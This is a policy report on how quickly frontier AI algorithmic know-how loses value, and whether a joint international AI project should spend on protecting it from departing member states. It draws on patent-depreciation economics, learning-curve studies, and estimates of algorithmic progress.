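# How fast frontier AI know-how goes out of date, and what protecting it is worth

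## What a departing member would know, and why its age matters

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, at a cost few other organizations can afford. For several years, AI policy researchers have proposed that groups of countries pool their money, chips and scientists to build them. If a country joined such a project and later left, its researchers would take home what they had learned about building frontier models. The value of that knowledge to the departing member depends on how quickly it goes out of date.

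How quickly knowledge goes out of date affects how a joint project should organize its work from the start. Compartmentalization, which means showing each person or national team only the knowledge they need, limits what any one member can take away. It also slows research, because people who could help one another cannot talk freely. A project might accept slower research to protect knowledge that stays valuable for years, but it has much less reason to do so for knowledge that will be useless within a year.

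### How developers build a frontier model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn text into more text. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights to improve later ones. The resulting base model continues a passage fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it useful, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Running the finished model for users is called inference. The weights no longer change at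 this stage, though engineers can still make the model run faster or give better answers.

Developers measure the effort of training a model by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, that the chips perform. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Each operation uses chip time and electricity, so a method that reaches the same capability with fewer operations is worth roughly as much as the hardware it saves. The method's efficiency gain is the factor by which it reduces the operations needed. For example, a technique that needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a capability that used to take 3 × 10²⁵ has an efficiency gain of three.

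Such a technique is an algorithmic insight. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, defines the term as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding model weights and raw data. Someone who copies a file of weights can run the model the same day without doing any research, but has only that one model. Someone with the know-how has no model to run yet, but can build several generations of them if they also have the chips, data and engineers. The two also need different protection, because a project can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. They overlap somewhat, since someone who studies a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it.

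### The projects on paper

No group of countries yet trains frontier models together. The nearest thing is a few days old. On 2 December 2026 seven European states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion to start, which the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents as a home for long-term research based on open science. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The participating countries plan to give it 100 million hours of chip time a year, which amounts to some 11,400 chips running without a break. That is about the size of cluster that Belfield estimates for the GPT-4 generation, trained in 2022, so the laboratory will start well short of the frontier in computing power. A laboratory that publishes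 its results also leaves a departing member fewer secrets to take home. (Project Tapestry, which the press release *AI Alliance Advances Project Tapestry* (2026) also links to frontier AI, is a coalition of organizations and not a venture between governments.)

Closed projects, where a member's departure would be a real worry, exist only in proposals. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, sketches an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organization. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.) Nine founding members, led by the United States with 52 per cent of the votes, would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and would agree not to train frontier models on their own.

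The draft treaty attached to the note has no clause on a member leaving, but the note itself proposes safeguards against one kind of defection, the United States seizing the data centers once AGI exists. The leaders of every founding member would hold kill switches, and each founding member would keep part of the encrypted weights, which the project could decrypt only if two-thirds of the founding members agreed. The treaty also gives the organization ownership of all intellectual property, which settles who may lawfully use a method but does little about what researchers remember after they go home.

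Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies, modeled on the F-35 fighter program. The US government would make decisions after consulting the others, the computing clusters would be in the United States, and allies would use the resulting models through a remote connection or through licensed bodies that hold the weights. Allies "could always withdraw participation", which Belfield counts as a check on American decisions, but he sets no terms for withdrawal. He worries about adversaries stealing technical insights and proposes strict information security under the US national security community. He doesn't discuss an ally that acquires the same insights legitimately and then leaves. The closest he comes is noting that the F-35 program sorted its partners into three tiers, which differed partly in how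 much technology each received.

American companies or an American-led partnership would do most of the technical work under either plan, but allied governments could still learn about it through their scientists. Belfield and Forethought both give foreign talent as a reason for bringing allies in. Belfield singles out British and Canadian researchers, and Forethought expects that scientists from other countries would hesitate to help build AGI for the United States alone. If those scientists join, they will learn firsthand how the project works.

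The terms of membership would also affect how much the knowledge was worth to a country after it left. Under Forethought's draft, only members have the right to buy frontier chips, and a non-member that trains a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission loses all AI-related trade. A country that left to build its own models would probably have to rely on the chips it already owned. Efficient methods matter most to such a country, although they can't help much if it has too few chips.

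### What the staff would carry

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights by whether they apply to pretraining and other training-time work, to post-training, or to inference and deployment. These categories match how a laboratory is organized, but they are less useful for judging how quickly knowledge goes out of date, because each includes both lasting ideas and short-lived tricks. To judge that, it helps to separate four kinds of knowledge.

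Foundational insights are the ones that later methods build on. The standard example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which RAND classes as a training-time insight. Earlier language models processed text one word at a time. A transformer uses an operation called attention to relate all the words of a passage to each other at once, which lets thousands of chips share the work. Another example is the "Chinchilla" result of 2022, which showed that many developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They would have done better using the same compute to train a smaller model on more data. Insights like these can be stated briefly. Participants in a RAND workshop pointed out that the idea behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A researcher who understands it can take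 it across a border without any documents.

A recipe is the full set of choices behind a particular model: its architecture, data mix, settings and order of steps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose training team has found a combination of techniques and settings that reaches a given capability with substantially less compute than competitors need, saving hundreds of millions of dollars. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the company's data team, wants to know how the recipe responds to different mixes of data. If the company doesn't compartmentalize information, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. With even informal compartments, Dr. Chen gets a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, which is all her work requires. Because a recipe has many parts and precise values, a project can withhold most of it from people who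 need only a small part. That precision also ties the recipe to one generation of models, since settings that suit one size of model and one body of text may be wrong for the next.

Hardware-specific tuning adapts a model's computations to the chips that run them. One example is FlashAttention, which RAND lists among its inference and deployment insights, though developers also use it in training. It computes the same attention operation but reorders the steps so that the chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. The principle applies to many kinds of chip, but code optimized for one model of chip often doesn't carry over to another, and engineers may have to rewrite it when the hardware changes. A departing member that lost access to the project's suppliers and had to use a different make of chip would immediately lose part of the value of this knowledge, however recent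 it was.

Pipeline experience is what a team learns by running large training efforts, including what fails and how to fix it. RAND's scheme has no separate heading for it, but its definition of an insight includes practical know-how, and the report mentions tacit knowledge held only in experts' minds. Spending by the Chinese company DeepSeek gives a rough idea of how much of this experience a team can build up. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of compute, a figure it said excluded earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware served other purposes too, so the gap between the two figures does not measure what the experiments cost. A finished recipe records the choices that worked,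 but the people who ran the trials also know which ones did not. They may know, for example, when a sudden jump in a model's error halfway through a run is harmless and when it calls for a restart.

A member's researchers would bring home some mixture of all four, depending on where they had worked. In RAND's workshop, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a project can't assume that its most valuable knowledge will also be the hardest to carry away.

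### Two arguments about age

The case against spending much on protection starts from the speed of progress:

1. AI methods improve several-fold a year. For language models, RAND uses a figure of about threefold.
2. A country that leaves keeps the methods of the day it left, while the project goes on improving its own.
3. The gap therefore multiplies. At threefold a year, the departing member needs three times the project's compute to reach the same capability after one year, nine times after two and 27 times after three.
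4. Knowledge that far behind is worth little to the country that holds it.

Protecting the knowledge is therefore worth little too, and a project that compartmentalizes its research slows its own work to protect knowledge that would go out of date anyway. A treaty that required members to give notice before withdrawing, and closed their access in the meantime, would strengthen this argument because their knowledge would be older by the time they left.

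The arithmetic in step 3 is sound if the rate is correct. Steps 2 and 4 are easier to dispute. Step 2 assumes that researchers learn nothing new after they cross the border, either from their own work or from what others publish. Step 4 measures the knowledge by how far it is behind the project's latest methods, but a country may care about something else.

The opposing case starts from how methods relate to each other:

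1. New methods mostly extend old ones. FlashAttention is a faster way of computing attention, and it is useless to anyone who does not already have a model built on attention.
2. A team that has the base, and has experience of running a training pipeline, can add later improvements as it discovers them or reads about them.

On this view, a departing member takes home the means of making further progress, so protecting the base also protects years of future work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this argument some support. They write that training-time insights have historically brought "large, durable gains", and argue that if an adversary had obtained RLHF before its inventors described it in public, the advantage would have compounded with every later generation of models. This is a thought experiment, and they do not try to measure how much harm losing any particular insight would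 do.

The durability argument also holds only if the foundational knowledge is secret. Few insights are more fundamental than the transformer, but a departing member would gain nothing by taking it home, because it has been public since 2017. The argument therefore applies only to foundational insights the project has kept secret and to experience that can't be gained by reading. It is an open question how much of either a joint project would have.

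Even if progress is as fast as the first argument requires and as cumulative as the second requires, neither conclusion necessarily follows. Whether know-how is stale depends on what it is compared with, and neither side always specifies the comparison. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come close to addressing this when they discuss an insight's shelf life, the time for which it gives its holder an advantage over those who lack it. An insight can lose its value because a better method replaces it (supersession) or because other people discover it independently, and these can happen at different rates.

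Suppose that on the day a country leaves, the project's methods reach some capability with one unit of compute, and the best methods available outside need four. If the project's methods become three times more efficient each year, two years later they need a ninth of a unit. The departing member has learned nothing since and still needs one, so it is nine times less efficient than the project. Its head start, meaning its efficiency advantage over what it would have had without the project's knowledge, depends instead on how much outside methods have improved. The head start is still fourfold if outsiders still need four units, and it is gone if they now need only one.

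## Theory: what knowledge is worth while others catch up

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge an insight's shelf life by whether independent progress will supersede it and how soon another party will discover it. They expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. The advantage ends when the insight is superseded or rediscovered, whichever happens first. If outsiders would need five years to rediscover a technique but will have a better one in 18 months, the first technique's shelf life is 18 months.

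The staleness argument is based on how far the departing member falls behind the project, but the value of secrecy depends on how far ahead of outsiders the member is. Improvements that the project makes later and keeps secret leave the member further behind the project without reducing the member's lead over outsiders.

### A model of the head start

A simple model, which is this report's own and not a published estimate, compares the departing member's head start over outsiders with its gap behind the project. Suppose the project's methods become G times more efficient each year, and outsiders get each method L years after the project first uses it, through publication, a leak or rediscovery. The departing member leaves with everything the project knows and learns nothing more from it directly. From then on, it uses the better of the methods it took and those available outside.

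On the day the member leaves, outside methods are L years behind, so its head start is G^L. Outsiders then gradually catch up on the methods it took with it, so after t years the head start is G^(L − t). When t reaches L, the head start is 1, which means no advantage. The table shows the head start for two speeds of progress and two lags.

| Efficiency gain per year (G) | Outsiders' lag (L) | Head start on the day of exit | Head start ends after | Total advantage over time |
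|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 1.44 | 4 months | 0.06 |
| 10 | 4 months | 2.15 | 4 months | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1 year | 3 | 1 year | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 year | 10 | 1 year | 1.15 |

The last column combines the size of a head start with its length. Because efficiency advantages multiply, it adds up the logarithm of the head start over time. That logarithm falls in a straight line from L × ln G on the day of exit to zero L years later, so the area under the line is (ln G) × L²/2. By comparison, a twofold advantage that lasted a full year would have a value of 0.69.

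The length of the lag affects the total advantage more than the speed of progress does. Going from threefold to tenfold progress a year roughly doubles the advantage, while going from a four-month lag to a one-year lag multiplies it by nine. Faster progress also increases the total, contrary to the staleness argument. If outsiders are always a year behind, a year of secrets is worth more in a field where methods improve tenfold a year than in one where they improve threefold.

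The same model limits how far a departing member can fall behind the project. The staleness argument put it 27 times behind after three years of threefold progress. But once outside methods overtake the ones it took, the member can switch to them, and from then on it trails the project by L years like everyone else. With a one-year lag, it is never more than three times less efficient than the project. A 27-fold gap can open only if outsiders trail by at least three years, and in that case the member left with a head start of at least 27-fold and took three years or more to lose it. (The exception is a project that becomes more secretive after the member has gone, so that the lag grows.)

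The staleness argument is stronger if outsiders can make up for the secret with other methods of their own. Suppose the secret is a particular set of techniques that cuts the compute needed by a factor of four. If outside methods improve threefold a year, outsiders catch up in about 15 months. If those methods improve tenfold a year, outsiders catch up in only seven months and the total advantage falls by half, so faster progress does make the knowledge go stale sooner in this case.

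Whether a fixed lag or a fixed gap is more accurate depends on how outsiders catch up. A fixed lag fits a technique they can get only by waiting for it to leak or by repeating the project's work, if that takes about as long in a fast field as in a slow one. If they can bypass the technique, a fixed gap fits better. To estimate how long its secrets will last, a project therefore needs to know both how fast the field is progressing and whether faster progress helps outsiders catch up sooner.

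### When a head start changes the date

A government worried about a departing member may care more about when that member can build one particular thing than about the member's average efficiency. Suppose a dangerous capability, such as planning a cyberattack on a power grid, takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with the recipe the member took home. Public methods initially need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but they become three times as efficient each year, so they match the recipe after one year. Suppose also that the compute the member can put into a single training run grows 1.4-fold a year, a slow rate that might be realistic for a country with poor access to new chips.

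The member starts with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little more than Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, and needs ten times as much compute to reach the capability with public methods. Its compute grows 1.4-fold each year while the requirement falls threefold, so the shortfall shrinks by a factor of 4.2 a year and the member reaches the capability after 1.6 years. With the recipe, it needs only 3.3 times its starting compute, but the recipe does not improve, so growth in compute alone would take 3.6 years to close the shortfall. Public methods match the recipe after one year, so the member switches to them and reaches the capability after 1.6 years, the same as without the recipe.

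A member with more compute gets some use from the recipe before it goes out of date.

| Member's compute at exit (FLOP) | Public methods | Arrival with the recipe | Arrival without it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | improve threefold a year | 1.6 years | 1.6 years | none |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | improve threefold a year | 0.66 years | 0.92 years | 3 months |
| 10²⁶ | improve threefold a year | at once | 0.77 years | 9 months |
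| 3 × 10²⁵ | do not improve | 3.6 years | 6.8 years | 3.3 years |

In this example, the recipe saves time only for members that start with between about 7 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with less compute reach the capability after public methods have overtaken the recipe, and those with more can reach it immediately with public methods. The largest saving is nine months, for a member that starts with exactly the 10²⁶ FLOP the recipe requires.

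If public methods stop improving, however, the recipe remains worth as much as tripling the member's compute for as long as the member needs it. With compute growing 1.4-fold a year, the member would take 3.3 years to triple it. Public progress could slow sharply if a joint project hired most of the leading researchers and published nothing. Each of the project's secrets would then be worth more to a member that left, because there would be less to learn elsewhere.

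The result also depends on how fast the member can add chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, the member that starts from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP reaches the capability after about nine months with the recipe and ten without it. The recipe now saves about five weeks, because the member reaches the capability before public methods overtake the recipe. Fast growth helps the member use the recipe in time, but it also shortens the wait without the recipe.

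In every row of the table, the member eventually catches up. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about controls on dangerous AI in general. In its framework, actors weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. After someone has demonstrated a capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring even if policy stays the same. Measures that raise the cost, such as export controls, delay this for a limited time. Sytsma recommends using that time to build defenses, particularly controls on the other inputs someone needs to turn an AI capability into harm. On this reasoning, a three-month delay is worth having if defenders can do something useful in that time.

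### Building on the recipe, or lacking the means to use it

So far we have assumed that a developer uses either the recipe or the public methods, but some techniques can be combined. A faster way of computing attention still helps after someone publishes a better data mix, because the two improve different parts of training. Suppose the recipe's threefold advantage comes entirely from such techniques and outsiders do not rediscover them. The member that starts from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can then add each public improvement to the recipe. It reaches the capability after 0.84 years instead of 1.6, a saving of nine months, whereas under the earlier assumption the recipe saved no time. A project would therefore want to know whether outsiders are likely to replace its methods or add to them.

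A departing member can also do its own research. Suppose its staff bring home enough experience to double the recipe's efficiency every year, and that without this experience the country could only copy public methods. Its head start then lasts 2.7 years instead of one, and it reaches the dangerous capability after 1.17 years instead of 1.6.

But the country might have been able to do that research anyway. If its scientists could achieve the same yearly doubling starting from public methods, and could combine their improvements with new public ones, the country would arrive after 1.08 years with or without the recipe. Follow-on research extends the head start only if what the staff learned in the project makes them better researchers than they would have been without it. The durability argument therefore depends more on pipeline experience than on any particular recipe.

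Lack of compute can make the recipe useless to a member. One that starts with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs 3.2 years to reach the capability with or without the recipe. Lack of data or engineers can also be an obstacle. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an adversary who cannot use a stolen insight might still sell or pass it to someone who can, or use it to fill one specific gap. In the example, a buyer that already has 10²⁶ FLOP would gain nine months from a recipe that saves the seller no time. A project could therefore badly underestimate the risk if it considers only the departing member's own chips.

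### What economists mean by depreciation

For decades, economists have studied how knowledge ages, mostly to work out what companies earn from research and development (R&D). They distinguish the income a piece of knowledge brings in from its usefulness, and this distinction helps explain why the staleness and durability arguments can both sound right.

In *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags* (1984), Pakes and Schankerman point out that a machine loses value partly because it wears out, but knowledge does not wear out. An inventor's revenues fall because others learn to use the invention and new inventions displace it. They list the movement of scientific staff as one way knowledge spreads. If a country left a joint AI project and took its scientists with it, its departure would help reduce what the remaining members could earn from their methods, even though the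 methods would work as well as before.

Pakes and Schankerman used European patent records from the 1930s to estimate how fast revenues from a patent fall. Owners had to pay a rising annual fee to keep a patent in force, and had reason to pay only if the year's revenue from the patent at least covered the fee. The rate at which they let patents lapse therefore indicates how fast revenues were falling. Fees rose faster in some countries than in others, so Pakes and Schankerman could separate the effect of rising fees from that of falling revenues. They estimated that revenues fell by 25 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 18 to 36 per cent. At 25 per cent a year, revenue halves in a little under three years. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed a decline of 4 to 7 per cent a year.

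A survey of about 35 companies gave similar results. The companies considered the products of their applied R&D "virtually obsolete" after eight to eleven years on average. Pakes and Schankerman calculated that if an obsolete product earns 5 to 15 per cent of its original revenue, its revenue has declined by 17 to 38 per cent a year.

Later estimates disagree widely. *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) lists a dozen studies with results from slightly below zero to 46 per cent a year. The paper avoids some of the usual assumptions by using inventors' estimates of the revenue from 2,259 inventions with Australian patent applications filed between 1986 and 2005. Revenue fell by 8 to 9 per cent a year in the first two years and by 1 to 5 per cent a year after that. The published version, *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations*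 (2018), puts the rate at 2 to 7 per cent. A granted patent slowed the decline by one or two percentage points.

None of these rates can be used to estimate how long an AI secret keeps its value. Patent applicants disclose how their inventions work in the hope of gaining a legal right to exclude others, while an AI developer that relies on secrecy does neither. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe say that their results do not cover inventions that companies keep secret, which may lose value more slowly in some cases. They suggest that the Coca-Cola formula would probably have lost its value much faster if it had been patented. The rates also describe revenue rather than training efficiency. Still, the contrast with AI is large. In the model above, with threefold progress a year, the head start shrinks by two-thirds every year until it disappears.

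The more useful part of their paper for a joint project is its distinction between private and social depreciation. Imitation can destroy the inventor's profits without reducing the invention's value to society, and may even increase that value by making the invention available to more people. A member that wants to sell AI services would see its profits fall as competitors adopted the same methods. A member that wants a model for its own intelligence service cares mainly about whether the methods still produce one, and imitation doesn't change that. But once others have the same methods, this member could have obtained them without joining the project, so secrecy would have achieved little by then.

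Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, tried to measure both kinds of aging. To measure the loss of market value, they studied 567 large American firms between 1965 and 1981. A firm that stopped inventing lost about 4 per cent of its value a year relative to its industry, on average across sectors, and about 25 per cent in the drug industry. To measure how quickly knowledge became less useful to later inventors, they traced more than 80,000 citations from recent patents to older ones. Knowledge lost an average of about 7 per cent of its usefulness a year over the twentieth century, and the rate rose from about 3 per cent at the start to between 10 and 12 per cent in 1990. But inventors may stop citing an idea because everyone now takes it for granted, in which case 7 per cent would overstate how quickly foundational insights lose their usefulness.

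Caballero and Jaffe also found that their model fitted the citations much better when ideas aged with the number of later inventions than when they aged with time. This supports the staleness argument, because a field that produces new methods quickly also makes old ones obsolete quickly. But they modeled the spread of knowledge as happening over calendar time, and found that ideas took one to two years on average to reach other inventors. If AI resembles their patents in both respects, faster progress shortens the time before a better method replaces a secret one, but does little to shorten the time before the secret gets out.

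### How organizations forget

A departing member can also lose its advantage even if outsiders make no progress, because its staff forget what they knew or take other jobs. RAND's two-part definition does not include this kind of loss. It matters most for pipeline experience, which teams maintain through practice.

The best-known measurements come from factories. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple found evidence in wartime shipbuilding that a producer's experience fades unless it is renewed. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* applied their approach to the L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of these planes between 1970 and 1984. Under the traditional learning curve, the labor needed for each plane falls steadily as the total number built rises. At Lockheed, it fell to about a sixth of its original level by the 112th plane and then rose again, as output swung between 4 and 42 planes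 a year.

Benkard's explanation replaces the total number of planes built with a stock of experience that shrinks over time. Each month's stock is a fraction δ of the previous month's, plus the planes built during that month. He estimated δ at 0.96, so 61 per cent of the experience a company has at the start of a year survives to the end of it. Argote and her colleagues had found faster forgetting. Benkard also estimated that doubling experience reduces the labor per plane by 35 to 40 per cent. Together, these estimates imply that a company that stopped production for a year would need roughly 35 to 45 per cent more labor for its next plane than for the last one it built.

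Experience also carried over only partly between products. In 1978 Lockheed began building a version with a shorter fuselage alongside the original, in the same plants. Benkard's estimates imply that the two shared only about 70 per cent of their production tasks. He treats this as an upper limit on how much experience would carry over to a different aircraft program.

Other economists doubt that organizations forget so much. In work described by the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, they examined the cost of building the L-1011 and MD-80 airliners around labor strikes. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes and soon returned to their usual levels, possibly because managers and supervisors kept working and so kept their knowledge of production. But Benkard's figures would also predict only a modest rise after a short stoppage, about 8 or 9 per cent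 after the three-month strike at Lockheed in 1977, so the two findings may be closer than they look. The strike evidence suggests that an organization can keep much of its know-how if the right people stay.

Aircraft assembly is a poor guide to how fast AI researchers would forget. Much of Lockheed's learning came from workers repeating manual tasks, and its union contract made the forgetting worse because a single job opening could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them. Benkard contrasts this with chemical plants and chip factories, where engineers learn mainly by analyzing output and adjusting the process, but he does not estimate how quickly that knowledge fades. Training a large AI model is closer to this kind of work, and engineers can write down many of the adjustments they make.

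The value of what a departing member's staff knew would depend a good deal on how soon they could go back to large training runs. A country with a computing cluster ready could put them to work on similar problems within weeks. If it first had to spend two years buying chips and building a data center, some of the staff would probably take other jobs, and the rest would have to adapt what they remembered to unfamiliar machines.

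## Statistical estimates of how fast AI methods improve

The head-start model used progress rates of threefold and tenfold a year. Researchers can't observe such rates directly, so they estimate them from past models. They know roughly how much compute went into many of these models and how well the models perform, and they attribute any improvement that the extra compute can't explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth left over after counting inputs such as labor and capital. The estimate also includes the effects of anything the researchers did not measure, such as better training text, and of any errors in the compute figures.

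### Two ways to estimate the rate

In the simpler method, researchers choose a fixed level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. If the first model to reach some test score needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another reached it two years later with 10²⁴ FLOP, methods improved ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

Fitting a line to the training compute of similarly capable models over time requires few assumptions, but each line is usually fitted to only a few models, so one unusual model can change its slope. Anson Ho (2026), in the newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, gives an extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, but used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two points implies that methods improve fivefold a month, or more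 than 200 million-fold a year.

In earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI found that the choice of capability level could also change the estimate by about a factor of ten. Progress looks slow at an easy level, which old methods could have reached with a little more compute, and fast at a hard level, for which they might have needed an almost unlimited amount.

The other method fits one equation to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied it to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and most later work starts from their result. They used a standard equation for a model's error in predicting text, L:

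L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D each by a fixed percentage every year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives a single rate of progress.

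*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency improved a little under threefold a year, with a range from just under twofold to about sixfold. Policy documents still rely on figures like these. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold and attributes it to a 2024 study.

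The range is probably too narrow. Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, has updated the study's data and now reports an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold. The study also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reasoning training and other post-training methods that have since become important. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation, some of which let the benefit of extra scale change over time. Those versions fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose, so they could not tell from the data whether new methods help small and large models equally.

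### Laboratories differ

The equation assumes that on any given date every laboratory's methods are equally good. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could badly bias the result, because laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small trials.

If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, anyone fitting the equation will attribute some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimate progress in methods. The estimate will be too high if laboratories with excellent methods instead stop adding data once they are ahead of their rivals, because data will then look less useful than it is.

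Whitfill's evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the rate, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. If the same correction applied to their whole result, a gain of nearly threefold a year would shrink to about 12 per cent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

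Whitfill also simulated the problem, using the real dataset sizes and dates but setting the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year. The usual calculation gave 16.5 per cent when better methods tended to go with more data, and 93 per cent when they tended to go with less. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume. Anson Ho accepts that the objection is potentially devastating.

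One remedy is to estimate a separate level of efficiency for each developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for ten major developers, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so this is a reduction of roughly 3.5-fold a year.

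That is close to the older estimate, but the agreement depends on which years and which models are included. All of the measured progress came between the first and middle parts of the period. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 122 models from major developers, shared progress over the whole period fell to about 2.2-fold, which was not statistically distinguishable from no progress. Their method also can't correct for a developer that changes its approach from one model to the next. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

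The developers' own advantages were also large. Microsoft was an estimated 60 or so times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft's small Phi models, which Anson Ho mentions as an example of what synthetic training data can do, probably explain much of its figure. That kind of advantage depends partly on having a stronger model to generate the data, and a departing member might not have one.

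Mertens and colleagues found that these advantages mattered least at the frontier, where differences in compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. They mattered more for reaching a modest capability with little compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with company-specific methods and shared progress contributing about equally. A departing member would therefore gain more from the project's methods if it wanted to reproduce an existing capability with little compute than if it wanted to overtake the project.

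### Running a model and catching up with one

Other estimates cover the cost of using trained models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first posted November 2025) calculates what it cost to run various models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

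Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download and run, since rival providers should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided by the improvement in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better methods. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 3.2-fold, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

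The result depends on which models they include. When they included all the downloadable models on the science test, not only those offering the best value, they found no clear improvement after adjusting for hardware. Before any adjustment, the price of reaching a high score also fell much faster (31-fold a year) than the price of reaching a low one (1.7-fold). And being able to run a model more cheaply does not necessarily let a country train one more cheaply.

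The highest estimates come from a December 2025 analysis of catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once someone has reached it. The analysis drew trend lines through models from 2023 to 2025 at fixed levels of capability. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). The speed of catch-up is closer to what a joint project needs to know, since a departing member's head start ends when outsiders catch up.

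One critic replied that the result depended on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. When the analyst removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim.

The critic's broader complaint, that the method is unreliable, is harder to answer. The estimated yearly gain ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, depending on the level of capability. Recent models may also score well because their developers trained them with particular tests in mind, or because they reason at length before answering, which saves training compute but uses more compute for each answer. Anson Ho reports that the analyst's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

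### Similar numbers for different things

AI companies can measure their own progress much better than outsiders can, but they publish little about it. One of the few figures comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that better methods raised efficiency perhaps fourfold a year. He called the gain from each innovation a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 lets a company get coding performance for $5 million that used to cost $10 million. He wrote that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find ones of about 2, and occasionally find one of about 10.

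A fourfold gain can come from eight small multipliers or two medium ones. A joint project would want to know which is more typical. If a year's progress consists of many small improvements in different parts of the system, a researcher who works on one part will leave with only a fraction of it, but if it comes from one or two large ideas, everyone who hears about them can leave with most of it.

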